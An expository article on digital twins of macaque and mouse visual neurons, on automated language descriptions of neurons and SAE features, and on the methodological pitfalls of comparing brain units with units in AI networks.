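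### Building a digital twin

Researchers can show a digital twin a million images, which they can't do with an animal. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, described a full cycle of recording, modelling and returning to the animal. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) shows these steps in detail, using twins of neurons in two macaque visual areas, V1 and V4. V4 is a middle stage of the pathway for object recognition.

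They first recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while monkeys kept their eyes on a small dot. Each session included 7,500 to 15,000 different images, plus a small set that the monkeys saw 20 to 50 times.

Next they trained a model with two parts. A *core*, shared by all the neurons, turns each image into a map of features. A *readout* for each neuron then predicts its response from the features at one place on the map. For the V1 neurons, the prediction for neuron n and image x has the form

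rₙ(x) = g(wₙ · φ(x, pₙ) + bₙ)

Here φ(x, pₙ) is the list of features that the core computes at position pₙ, which corresponds to the centre of the neuron's receptive field, and g is a simple nonlinear function. The model learns the position, the weights wₙ and the constant bₙ separately for each neuron. Because the neurons share a core, the model needs fewer recordings from each one than it would take to train a separate image-processing network per neuron. Walker and colleagues trained a three-layer core on the neural data. Karantzas and colleagues started from networks that had already learned to classify images, and they adjusted the core for V1 but left it fixed for V4.

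They then tested the predictions on images kept out of training. For each neuron, they correlated the predicted responses with the recorded ones, which they averaged over repeats to reduce noise. For neurons with a correlation above 0.4, they used the model to predict responses to 1.2 million photographs and collected the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses for each neuron. They also made new images by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise or lower the predicted response.

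The last step is to show the best candidate images to the same animal while recording from the same cells. Without this test, a "preferred image" describes only the model's responses.

### What happened when the images went back to the animal

Walker and colleagues ran the cycle on mouse V1. In a preprint of the work, Froudarakis, Tolias and colleagues (2018) reported that the model's images drove their target cells significantly better than the best stimuli from linear models. One of the researchers told Medical Xpress (2019) that certain neurons preferred checkerboards or sharp corners to the simple edges expected from textbook accounts.

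Willeke and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, did the same with single neurons in macaque V4. They recorded responses to natural images, fitted the model and picked the session's six best-predicted cells. They then generated an image for each cell and showed it to the monkey the same day. As a control, they searched 5,000 new photographs for the seven crops that the model ranked highest for each cell, and matched them to the generated image in size, position and contrast. Across 55 neurons from one monkey, the cells responded more strongly to the generated images than to the photographs, though the two often looked alike. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.61, the same as for ordinary photographs.

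This is good evidence that the method works for cells that the model predicts well. But the average correlation across all 1,200-plus neurons that Willeke and colleagues recorded was only 0.43, and the closed-loop test provides little evidence about the poorly predicted ones.

Reviewers also raised a problem that affects comparisons with AI. Willeke and colleagues found that their V4 neurons fell into groups resembling the units of an image classifier, but the core of their twin was itself an image classifier, ResNet50. One reviewer asked whether the network was "just re-stating what it already knows". The in vivo test partly addresses this concern, since a generated image that drives a real cell is not purely a product of the model. Still, another core might have led to different images that worked equally well. Karantzas and colleagues therefore passed their V4 images to a second model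 with a different architecture, trained from scratch on the neural data, and it also ranked them at the extremes.

Prediction scores alone can't settle such doubts. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, compared twins of mouse V1 that had the same training data but different image-processing designs. In twins that predicted better, a simple probe could generally read more information from the internal activity. But twins with similar scores could differ substantially in what their internal units responded to. The recordings constrain a twin's output much more tightly than its internal workings, which matters when comparing its hidden units with those of an AI model.

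### The neurons that drop out

The cut-off of 0.4 kept 98% of Karantzas and colleagues' V1 neurons but only 52% of their V4 neurons (205 of 394). They attribute the loss in V4 partly to more complex tuning and partly to context the model did not receive, such as the surroundings of each image crop.

Dropping poorly predicted neurons is sensible, since an inaccurate twin would give an inaccurate description. But it can badly distort claims about a whole brain area. If 164 of the 205 remaining V4 neurons (80%) preferred textures, the share among all 394 could be anywhere from 42% to 90%, because the preferences of the 189 dropped neurons are unknown. Neurons with complicated preferences are probably harder to predict, so the neurons that remain may also be the easiest to describe in words. Karantzas and colleagues checked one possible bias and found that prediction accuracy was only weakly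 related to how selectively a neuron fired.

Neurons without good twins are left out of the analysis, while every unit in an artificial network can be included. If 90% of the units and 90% of the remaining neurons have clear descriptions, the two figures therefore aren't comparable. One remedy would be to build twins of the artificial units too, using the same number of images and similar added noise, and to drop the units whose twins miss the same cut-off.

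### Images that suppress a cell

Most descriptions rely on the images that drive a unit hardest, which works well for a unit that is otherwise silent. Karantzas and colleagues found that many neurons in V1 and V4 fire steadily while the monkey looks at a grey screen, and that images can lower their activity as well as raise it. One kind of feature drives such a neuron and another suppresses it.

To separate the two types, the researchers sorted each neuron's predicted responses to the 1.2 million photographs and measured the skewness of the distribution, which is high when a neuron responds strongly to a few images and barely at all to the rest. They classed neurons with a skewness below 2 as non-sparse, though there was no natural break at that value. This group included 168 of the 205 V4 neurons. For non-sparse neurons, the least activating images resembled one another about as closely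 as the most activating ones did. In V4, the least activating images might share a contour, a colour combination or a texture.

A simulated complex cell showed no coherent pattern among its least activating images, so the pattern doesn't follow automatically from the method. The recordings also support the pattern. Among the test images the monkeys had seen, the one with the lowest predicted response in a non-sparse neuron usually produced a recorded response below the neuron's baseline. For sparse neurons, the image with the lowest predicted response could rank almost anywhere by recorded response, because these neurons had hardly any activity to suppress. However, Karantzas and colleagues did not show the monkeys the newly found suppressing images.

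A V4 neuron's most and least activating images only partly account for its responses. The researchers scored about 200,000 images by their similarity to each of these two extremes. The two scores explained an average of 23% of the variance in the predicted responses of non-sparse neurons, compared with 4% when random images replaced the extremes. The researchers saw no consistent relationship between the feature that drives a neuron and the one that suppresses it, so they could not infer the second from the first.

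"Responds to curved contours" would therefore be true of some of these cells but leave out half of their selectivity. Cammarata's way of counting would split such a cell into two poles, each of which might have a clear description. Researchers need to use the same convention for the brain and the network. They also need to rank images by an artificial neuron's values before ReLU, because ReLU sets the values for all the suppressing images to zero.

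Responses between the extremes need testing too. In *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, Wang (2025) warns that a model can predict responses almost perfectly while relying on spurious correlations. Wang proposes using the model to alter images so that they should produce specified low, medium and high levels of activity, then checking whether the real neuron responds as predicted.

### The image generator as a variable

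Another approach uses the cell's activity, rather than a twin, to guide the search. A computer generates a batch of images, the animal sees them, and a search algorithm uses the cell's firing rate for each image to choose the next batch. This avoids relying on researchers' guesses about what the cell might respond to. In the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* (2026), Binxu Wang says that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap". However, the generator has its own biases because it makes some kinds of images much more readily than others.

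Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured how much this matters by comparing two image generators: DeePSim, which makes texture-like patterns that rarely contain whole objects, and BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures with an object in the middle. For each recording site, they ran separate searches with each generator and showed the monkeys the two sets of images mixed together. The table gives the number of searches that significantly raised the firing rate. The posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT) is a later stage than V4.

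| Area | DeePSim (textures) | BigGAN (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A researcher using only BigGAN might have concluded that the V1 sites had no clear preference. In PIT, both generators worked about equally well but led to different descriptions. At one site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass, and the two images evoked similar firing rates. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image could naturally have labeled the site's preference "birds".

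Wang and Ponce think that such sites respond to a local feature that both images contain, in this case a curved edge that also forms the bird's neck. To test this, they mapped which parts of the images best accounted for each site's responses. The median correlation between maps from the two generators was 0.13 when the maps came from the same site and 0.004 when they came from different sites. This suggests that the sites respond to shared local features rather than having unrelated preferences, but 0.13 is low, and many individual sites could be exceptions.

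In the same experiment on image classifiers, units reached higher activations with DeePSim in every layer tested, including the last, where each unit stands for an object category. PIT, by contrast, had no such overall preference for textures. If Wang and Ponce had used DeePSim alone, they would have missed this difference between brain and network.

The shape of a tuning curve depended on how well the search had gone. Wang and Ponce started from the final BigGAN image and changed it step by step in various directions. After successful searches, 52% of the curves with significant tuning were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps, which kept rising or falling. After unsuccessful searches, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% were ramps. A ramp may be one side of a bell whose peak the search never reached, so a conclusion such as "the rounder the better" could be wrong beyond the range tested.

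The two generators differ in design, training and size as well as in the pictures they make, so the study can't show which difference matters most. Hand-made stimuli have this problem too. In *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas*, neurons that preferred natural scenes also preferred gratings with very fine or very coarse stripes over those in between, which nobody would have predicted from the photographs.

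### Timing, position and attention

A brain and a network can receive different stimuli even when both are shown the same image file. Karantzas and colleagues showed monkeys 15 images in a row, each for 120 milliseconds with no gap, so the response to one image could depend on the one before. The monkeys' network twin received each image on its own, as an image classifier normally does.

The researcher also has to choose which part of a cell's response to count. For V4, Karantzas and colleagues counted spikes from 60 to 160 milliseconds after an image appeared, while *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used 70 to 160. This choice can change the result. In PIT, Wang and Ponce found that texture images drew more activity up to about 90 milliseconds and object images drew more from 110 onwards. An ordinary image classifier gives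 each unit one activation per image, with no early or late part. The switch that Shi and colleagues found suggests that a face unit in such a network might match a face cell's early response but not its later one.

fMRI is far too slow to separate these phases. The blood-oxygen signal peaks roughly five seconds after the neural activity and fades over several more, so responses to stimuli in quick succession run together. Researchers usually handle this by blurring and delaying the model's features in the same way, or by fitting separate weights for several delays. A mistake in the delay can attach a voxel's response to the wrong stimulus.

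The problem is worse for language, because a listener hears two or three words per second, or about five in a two-second scan, whereas a language model can process a whole transcript at once. A fair alignment is possible with GPT-type models, because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The researcher notes when each word was spoken, takes the activations at its last token, combines those that fall within the same scan, and applies the delay. Models that use context from both directions are unsuitable without changes, since their activations at one word may depend on words the listener hasn't heard yet. The amount of earlier text given to the model also matters. A transcript leaves out pitch, pauses and emphasis, so a voxel that responds to a raised voice could easily get a description such as "words about danger".

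Images need to be matched in position and size. Karantzas and colleagues centred small grey images on the receptive fields of their V1 neurons, but filled the whole screen for V4 and often used colour. These differences in presentation could by themselves explain some of the differences between the descriptions of the two areas. The V4 twin also received only the central part of each picture. An image's position can affect what a cell appears to respond to. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, monkeys saw large scenes shifted across a grid of positions, and a face cell fired most when a face in the scene lay over its receptive field. If the scene had been shown in only one position, the same cell might have seemed not to respond to a picture full of faces. For an artificial unit, the equivalent check is to find which part of the input can affect it and crop or shift the images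 to match.

Attention is the hardest to match. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* lists attention, engagement and the state of the body among the things that alter how the brain transforms its input. The monkeys in these experiments only had to hold their gaze, and a bored or thirsty monkey may respond differently to the same picture. The component called attention in transformers sets how much one token draws on another and has little to do with alertness. The closest thing a researcher can control in a language model is the prompt. If people in a scanner are told to listen for a particular name, the model should at least get the same instruction.

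### What a stimulus record should state

Another group can repeat a comparison only if it can reconstruct what each system received. Stating that both were shown natural images isn't enough. The record should cover at least the following:

| Item | Brain | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus set | Source, selection rule, number of stimuli and repeats | The same files, with results for any extra stimuli given separately |
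| Generated images | Generator, starting images, search method, number of rounds | The same settings |
| Size and position | Degrees of visual angle, point of gaze, receptive field | Crop, resizing, part of the input that affects the unit |
| Colour and contrast | Screen settings and any matching between images | Pixel scaling and any conversion to grey |
| Timing | Duration, gaps, order, response window, fMRI delay | Layer, token position, amount of earlier text |
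| Task and state | Instructions, reward, signs of alertness | Prompt and training task |
| Response range | Baseline and lowest responses as well as highest | Values before and after ReLU |
| Units left out | Number recorded, cut-off, number kept | The same cut-off, or a statement that there was none |

For digital twins, the record should also include the core and its training data, and mark every image that no animal saw. Karantzas and colleagues published their code, generated scenes, predicted responses and an index of the photographs they screened. With these, another group could run the same images through an AI model without recording from new neurons.

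## Writing a description from a unit's strongest responses

A digital twin can pick out the photographs at either end of a neuron's range, but someone still has to put into words what those photographs share. For a few neurons, a person can do this by looking. For hundreds of neurons or millions of SAE features, researchers now mostly hand the job to a language model. The usual recipe has five steps:

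1. Measure or predict the unit's response to a large set of stimuli, and rank them.
2. Collect the stimuli at the top of the ranking, and sometimes those at the bottom.
3. Ask a language model what they have in common.
4. Generate new stimuli from the answer alone.
5. Check whether the new stimuli drive the unit more strongly than unrelated ones do.

The last two steps guard against a plausible but wrong description, but they test only whether stimuli that fit the description drive the unit, not whether other stimuli fail to. If the strongest 15 photographs for the hypothetical cell whose firing depends on roundness all happened to show clocks, the model would probably answer "clocks". New pictures of clocks would then drive the cell at about 20 spikes per second, and the description would pass even though plates drive the cell just as well.

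### From paid annotators to GPT-4

Early automatic methods chose each neuron's label from a fixed list of concepts. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions of neurons in image models. It represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, masked to show only the regions where it is active. To train the system, the researchers made these image sets for about 20,000 neurons, showed each set to three people, and asked them what the regions had in common.

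MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

Here E is the set of image regions, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe those regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for an arbitrary neuron. The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose people would describe one neuron's regions as "animals" with probability 0.06 and as "grass near animals" with probability 0.04, but would use those phrases for an arbitrary neuron with probabilities 0.05 and 0.0001. "Animals" scores −2.2 and "grass near animals" scores −1.4, so MILAN picks the second.

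MILAN made odd mistakes on unfamiliar material, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. Its description of a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN depends on a hand-collected dataset, which limits its use on other tasks.

Large language models removed that dependence. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) gave GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activation beside each token and asked for a short explanation. In place of steps 4 and 5, a language model used the explanation alone to predict the neuron's activations on text, and the researchers scored the explanation by comparing these predictions with the real values. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, while the vast majority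 scored poorly. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), most later work on automated interpretability builds on this method. It has also become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. In a typical recent version, from *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a model describes a neuron from the contexts that activate it most strongly, then uses the description to predict which of 20 new examples will activate it.

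### Themes in random directions

A convincing theme is weak evidence that a unit matters to the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Annotators read the sentences that scored highest on various directions in BERT's final layer and looked for patterns. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets for directions that correspond to single units and in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

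The annotators rarely saw patterns in the random sentences, so they weren't simply imagining patterns. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that score highest on almost any direction will resemble one another. Steps 4 and 5 don't solve this problem, because new sentences on the same theme could well score highly on a random direction too.

The choice of text also shaped the descriptions. When the annotators read one coordinate's top sentences from three different collections, they wrote three confident but incompatible descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) adds that the collection determines which SAE features researchers can score, since a feature that never activates on the chosen text gives them no examples to describe.

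### One procedure for BERT and for voxels

*Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) applies the full method to both a language model and the human brain. Its procedure, SASC (Summarize and Score), works on any function that turns text into a single number, such as the strength of one direction in a language model or an encoding model's prediction for one voxel.

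SASC splits a body of text into three-word phrases, runs each phrase through the function and ranks the results. It draws 30 phrases at random from the top 50, and GPT-3 proposes five candidate explanations. For each candidate, GPT-3 then writes ten sentences on the theme and ten unrelated ones. The score is

score = [mean f(related) − mean f(unrelated)] / σ

where f is the function and σ is the standard deviation of its responses across the original phrases. If σ is 2, and the related sentences average 5 while the unrelated ones average 1, the score is 2. SASC keeps the candidate with the highest score.

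Singh and colleagues first tried SASC on 54 artificial functions, each built to respond to a known topic. It recovered the topic 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 67% when the phrases came from a randomly chosen dataset, and to 68% when the researchers added heavy noise to the responses. Without the scoring step, accuracy in these three tests was 75%, 54% and 46%. Scoring helped most with noisy responses, which is encouraging for brain data.

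They then turned to real units in BERT and the brain. The BERT units were directions that an earlier study had learned with a sparse-coding method related to SAEs. The brain data came from three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner. For each voxel, the researchers fitted an encoding model that predicted the voxel's response from the activations of LLaMA, a larger language model.

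| | BERT | fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| What SASC described | 1,500 learned directions, read at 13 layers | Encoding models of 1,500 well-predicted voxels |
| Source of the phrases | Wikipedia | Spoken stories |
| Mean score | 1.77 | 1.27 |
| Pattern in the scores | Higher in early layers, lower in late ones | Below BERT's early layers, similar to its last ones |
| Topics | Wide range, from word endings to sports | Similar range, but more social and perceptual themes |

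The voxel explanations are often appealing. One voxel's top phrases included "sliced cucumber", "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake", which GPT-3 summarised as food preparation. The extra social themes also fit earlier maps of how the brain responds to language. But relationships come up more often in people's stories about their lives than in Wikipedia, so some of the difference in topics could come from the choice of phrases. Singh and colleagues include a version with Wikipedia phrases for the voxels in an appendix, which is the fairer comparison with BERT. The choice of phrases also affects the scores, because σ depends on it.

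A larger problem is that a score of 1.27 describes the encoding model, not the voxel. To test the explanations on real brain responses, Singh and colleagues measured how close in meaning each explanation was to what the person was hearing, then correlated this with the recorded signal. The average rank correlation was 0.033 (standard error 0.002), which is clearly above zero but tiny. The encoding models averaged a correlation of 0.35 for the same voxels.

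Singh and colleagues reply that a short explanation will match very few passages in three test stories. The reply is fair, but it leaves little evidence that the explanations describe the voxels well. The explanations may also partly reflect how LLaMA groups phrases, because LLaMA supplied the features.

For 31 directions in BERT that people had also explained, SASC's explanations scored 1.6 on average and the human explanations scored 1.0. The whole difference comes from two directions, on which SASC scored 11.2 and 9.8. Without them, the averages are about 1.0 for SASC and 1.1 for people. People had described one of the two as detecting nouns in a list, while SASC's explanation was "different aspects of culture", followed by a list of five. GPT-3 may have written list-like sentences from that explanation, in which case the explanation would have scored well because of its list format rather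 than because the direction responds to culture.

### From 1.2 million photographs to a paragraph

Lad and colleagues applied the method to single neurons, using Karantzas and colleagues' recordings and digital twins. They described only the neurons that the twins predicted well (438 in V1 and 205 in V4), so the V4 results again leave out about half of the recorded cells.

The researchers used the twin to rank 1.2 million photographs by each neuron's predicted response and took the top 15. For non-sparse neurons, which have enough baseline activity to suppress, they also took the bottom 15.

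Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that reads both images and text, wrote a long paragraph about each photograph, describing its colours, textures, lighting and layout. Lad and colleagues used these captions because models like this are good at comparing many texts but poor at comparing many images. To check how much the captions preserved, they had an image generator, Imagen 4.0, redraw photographs from the captions alone. An image-comparison network rated the new pictures as closer to their originals than to random photographs.

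Gemini then read the 15 captions for one end of a neuron's range and wrote one paragraph describing that end. Lad and colleagues prompted it to say what the images shared, what varied, and where the key feature was in the frame, and to use visual terms instead of categories, such as "a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight" rather than "an eye". V1 descriptions mostly mentioned edges, the fineness of stripes and which side was brighter, while V4 descriptions combined shape, colour and texture. Neuroscientists already knew that V1 and V4 neurons prefer such features, and Lad and colleagues treat the V1 descriptions as a check that the method works.

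To test a description, Gemini turned it into 15 prompts for different pictures, and Imagen generated the pictures. The researchers then tried rotating each picture to angles around the full circle, shifting it by up to 1.5% of its width and resizing it by up to 10%. They kept whichever version produced the most extreme response from the twin. As a baseline, they adjusted random photographs in the same way.

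### How often the descriptions worked

The table shows the percentage of neurons whose best generated picture reached each threshold. The thresholds are based on each neuron's predicted responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

| Area and threshold | Neurons | Generated pictures | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, above 95th percentile | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above 99th percentile | 205 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
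| V1, above 95th percentile | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, above 99th percentile | 438 | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4, below 5th percentile | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4, below 1st percentile | 166 | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, below 5th percentile | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, below 1st percentile | 343 | 47.8% | 4.0% |

Descriptions of what drives a neuron worked about equally well in V1 and V4, while descriptions of what suppresses it worked in V4 but often failed in V1.

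The baseline is probably too lenient, though. Each neuron had 15 prompts, and the results count only its best picture. A random photograph has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%, so the best of 15 would land there 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without rotation. A baseline of 8% or 9% is too low to have come from the best of 15 photographs, and is closer to what a single one would give.

The main result holds against a stricter baseline. The best of 15 random photographs would pass the 99th percentile 14% of the time, far below the 84.4% and 80.6% that Lad and colleagues found. Rotation would raise the 14%, but probably not enough to reach those figures. The result for suppression in V1 looks weaker, because 56.6% is barely above the 54% expected by chance. The evidence for suppression is better at the 1st percentile, where the generated pictures reached 47.8%.

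### Exact orientation

Many V1 neurons respond only to edges within a narrow range of angles. Lad and colleagues rotated every picture because the image generator could not produce an edge at the angle a given neuron prefers. Gemini's descriptions were also often vague or wrong about position, size and angle.

So the V1 result doesn't show that the descriptions captured orientation. Suppose one neuron prefers lines at 20 degrees and another prefers lines at 110 degrees, and both get the description "a thin dark line on a pale background". The generator draws a line, the rotation finds the best angle for each neuron, and both descriptions pass. But neither description includes the neuron's preferred orientation, which Hubel and Wiesel's tuning curves were designed to measure and which differs by 90 degrees between the two neurons.

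The random photographs went through the same rotations, so the words must have contributed something, such as the thinness of the line or its contrast. Orientation is better described by a number than a sentence, so a description of a V1 cell could give the preferred angle in degrees alongside the text. Anyone comparing such a cell with an artificial edge detector would need the angle, because "responds to edges" fits a large share of the units in both systems.

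Lad and colleagues offer two main explanations for the failures of suppression in V1. One is that many different changes can suppress the same neuron. Karantzas and colleagues found that V1 neurons could be sensitive to shifts in orientation, the fineness of stripes, the position of light and dark bands, and texture. A one-paragraph description of a neuron may cover only one of these.

The other explanation, that language models and image generators handle fine visual detail poorly, fits the results less well. Lad and colleagues suggest that a rough picture should be more likely to fall within the broad range of images that suppress a neuron than within the narrow range that drives it. That would make suppression the easier test, but it was the harder one in V1.

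### Do similar neurons get similar descriptions?

Descriptions could work for each neuron separately and still fail to capture the relationships between neurons. If neurons A and B both prefer glossy round shapes and neuron C prefers fine grids, the descriptions of A and B should be similar, and the description of C should be different.

Lad and colleagues tested this with representational similarity analysis. They represented each neuron by the whole population's average response to the images that drove that neuron most strongly, then calculated the similarity between every pair of neurons. They did the same with other versions of the images, including the captions, the descriptions and the pictures generated from the descriptions. They then correlated the lists of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that a version preserved the relationships between neurons exactly.

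| Similarities between neurons, compared with those in the original responses | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual features of the original photographs | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Captions of those photographs | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Descriptions written from the captions | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Visual features of the generated pictures | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Responses to the generated pictures | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The last row covers the full process of turning images into words and the words back into images. Every correlation was far above those the researchers got by shuffling the neurons' labels, which almost never exceeded 0.03. But a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about 24% of the variance in the similarities between V4 neurons, and 0.25 accounts for about 6% in V1.

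Lad and colleagues suggest that V1 did worse because words and image generators struggle with its fine visual features. In the middle rows, however, the V1 captions still reached 0.51, and most of the loss came when Gemini condensed 15 captions into one description. This step caused no loss in V4. The captions are words too, so the limits of language can't be the whole explanation. Gemini may have dropped details from the V1 captions that distinguished one neuron from another, such as the direction of an edge. An average over several captions is also less noisy than a single description, which would favor the captions, but this is true in V4 as well.

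In V4, the responses to the generated pictures matched the original responses better than the descriptions did. Lad and colleagues conclude that generating the pictures recovers some of what the text had compressed. Part of the gain may arise simply because the same twin produced both sets of responses and would emphasise the same features in each.

### Three objections and the replies

No monkey saw the generated pictures. Lad and colleagues call tests in living animals an essential next step, but argue that they used only well-predicted neurons and that Willeke and colleagues had already confirmed a similar twin's predictions in V4. That confirmation covered only images meant to excite the neurons. Researchers have hardly tested in living brains whether the images a twin ranks lowest suppress a neuron, so the 97.6% for V4 is the more tentative of the two high figures.

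The second objection is that the models in the chain may agree for reasons unrelated to the brain. All 1.2 million photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection for training image models, and the training data of Gemini, Imagen and the V4 twin's core overlap heavily with it. A feature that is common in ImageNet is likely to be easy to caption and draw, and easy for the twin to recognise. Lad and colleagues answer that random ImageNet photographs do far worse on the same twin, so the descriptions must carry information about particular neurons.

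This reply deals with the twin but not with the captioner or the generator, because the random photographs went through neither. A closer control would be to show pictures generated from one neuron's description to the twin of another neuron. Those pictures would carry the same biases, so any remaining advantage for the right description would be specific to the neuron. Lad and colleagues accept that their results might not hold outside ImageNet-like images. They propose repeating the work with scientific images or art, and with twins whose cores learned from different data.

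Reaching the top 5% is much easier than matching the images that produced the description. The top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000 images, and the original 15 are the strongest of them. A generated picture could reach the top 5% while driving the neuron well below its maximum. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that their descriptions push neurons into the extreme part of their range. They suggest comparing the generated pictures with the original 15 for each neuron. This would need no new recordings, because the twin has already scored both sets.

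## Choosing a vocabulary that fits both systems

A paragraph of English adequately described most of Lad and colleagues' V4 neurons, but for V1 neurons it left out the exact orientation that distinguishes one from another. Researchers have also described units with equations, lists of concepts, answers to yes-or-no questions and small formal languages. A researcher comparing a brain with a network can report only the differences that the chosen vocabulary has terms for.

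### An equation for V1

The standard equation for a simple cell in V1 is the Gabor function, a patch of stripes that fades out from its centre:

G(x, y) = A · exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

where x′ = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ and y′ = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ

The point (x₀, y₀) is the centre of the receptive field, θ is the direction across the stripes, and f is the number of stripe cycles per degree of visual angle. The amplitude A sets the overall strength, while σ₁ and σ₂ set how far the patch extends across and along the stripes. The phase φ shifts the bright and dark bands, so a bright band runs through the centre at 0 degrees and an edge between bands does at 90 degrees. To predict the cell's response, a researcher multiplies the image's brightness at each point by the value of G there, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

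These eight numbers include the position, size and angle that Lad and colleagues' descriptions often lost. The equation also fits many filters in the first layer of trained image classifiers. Those filters often come in pairs with opposite weights, which means their φ values differ by 180 degrees. Comparing their stripe widths with a cell's requires deciding how large a pixel would look to the animal, because the filter's f is in cycles per pixel.

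The equation assumes that a cell adds up weighted brightness. Describing a complex cell takes at least two Gabors, with phases 90 degrees apart, whose outputs are squared and added. A single Gabor also can't describe the corners and checkerboards that excited some of the mouse neurons Walker and colleagues studied. Nobody has a comparable formula for a voxel that responds to talk of food preparation.

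### One curve unit in five forms

Cammarata, Goh and Carter (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied how units in several vision models respond to curves of different orientations and radii. Consider a hypothetical unit of this kind, with the response

r(α) = 10 exp(−α²/800) − 2 exp(−(α − 180)²/800)

The angle α, between −90 and 270 degrees, is how far the curve is rotated from an arch shaped like the top of a circle. The response, in standard deviations of the unit's activation, is 10 for an upright arch, about 6 for an arch tilted by 20 degrees, and −2 for an upside-down arch.

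| Form | Description of the unit | Kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | r(α), as above | Preferred angle, gradual fall-off, suppression | Responses to anything but clean curves |
| Fixed concept list | "Arch" | Easy counting across thousands of units | Angle, strength, suppression |
| Yes-or-no questions | "Does an edge bulge upwards?" with a positive weight, "Does an edge bulge downwards?" with a negative one | Suppression, and several features at once | Differences between stimuli with the same answer |
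| Structured language | An edge term with "curved" and "bulging upwards" attached | Similar wording for similar units | Whatever the grammar has no term for |
| Free text | "A smooth edge like the top of a circle, as on wheels and foreheads" | Unexpected details | Exact angles, consistent wording |

Describing units by their precise angles can reveal gaps in what a group of units responds to. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) plots the responses of curve neurons around a circle, with one direction for each orientation. The neurons' preferred orientations leave gaps, and features from a sparse autoencoder fill in missing orientations. Labelling every neuron "curve" would have hidden these gaps. The plots show activation in standard deviations, which also works for firing rates.

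However, an equation fitted to artificial curves can't describe a response to fur. *Curve Detectors* raises the possibility that a neuron also responds weakly to a second kind of stimulus that never appears among its strongest activations. The only way to find out is to examine its responses to ordinary images across its whole range of activations.

Concept lists have a longer history in AI. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which compares the parts of an image where a unit is active with regions that people have labelled, and gives the unit the concept with the best overlap. If the right concept isn't on the list, the unit gets the closest match instead. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units that respond where a finely detailed area meets a smooth one. These units often fire at the edge of an object, so a list that included "object boundary" but nothing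 about texture could easily give them that label, even though they also fire where the level of detail changes without any boundary.

### Questions and ratings

A set of questions is more flexible than a single label because each unit can give each question its own weight. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, applied this idea to three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. The model for each voxel has the form

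response ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where aᵢ is 1 if the answer to question i is yes and 0 if it is no. GPT-4 proposed 674 questions, such as whether the text mentions time, and smaller language models answered them for each ten-word stretch of the stories.

The answers predicted new responses with an average correlation of 0.116. That was 26% better than Eng1000, an earlier interpretable model with 985 word-based features, and 7% worse than the best model built on LLaMA's activations. In one participant, 29 questions were enough to outperform Eng1000. The question about physical settings had high weights in brain areas already known to respond to places.

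The method depends on correct answers, and a prediction score is a poor way to check them. Benara and colleagues trained a model that needed less compute to answer all the questions at once. Its answers differed from the original ones 11.5% of the time, yet the average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111, since each prediction uses many answers. A voxel's weights could therefore predict well even if the answers to one of the questions were often wrong.

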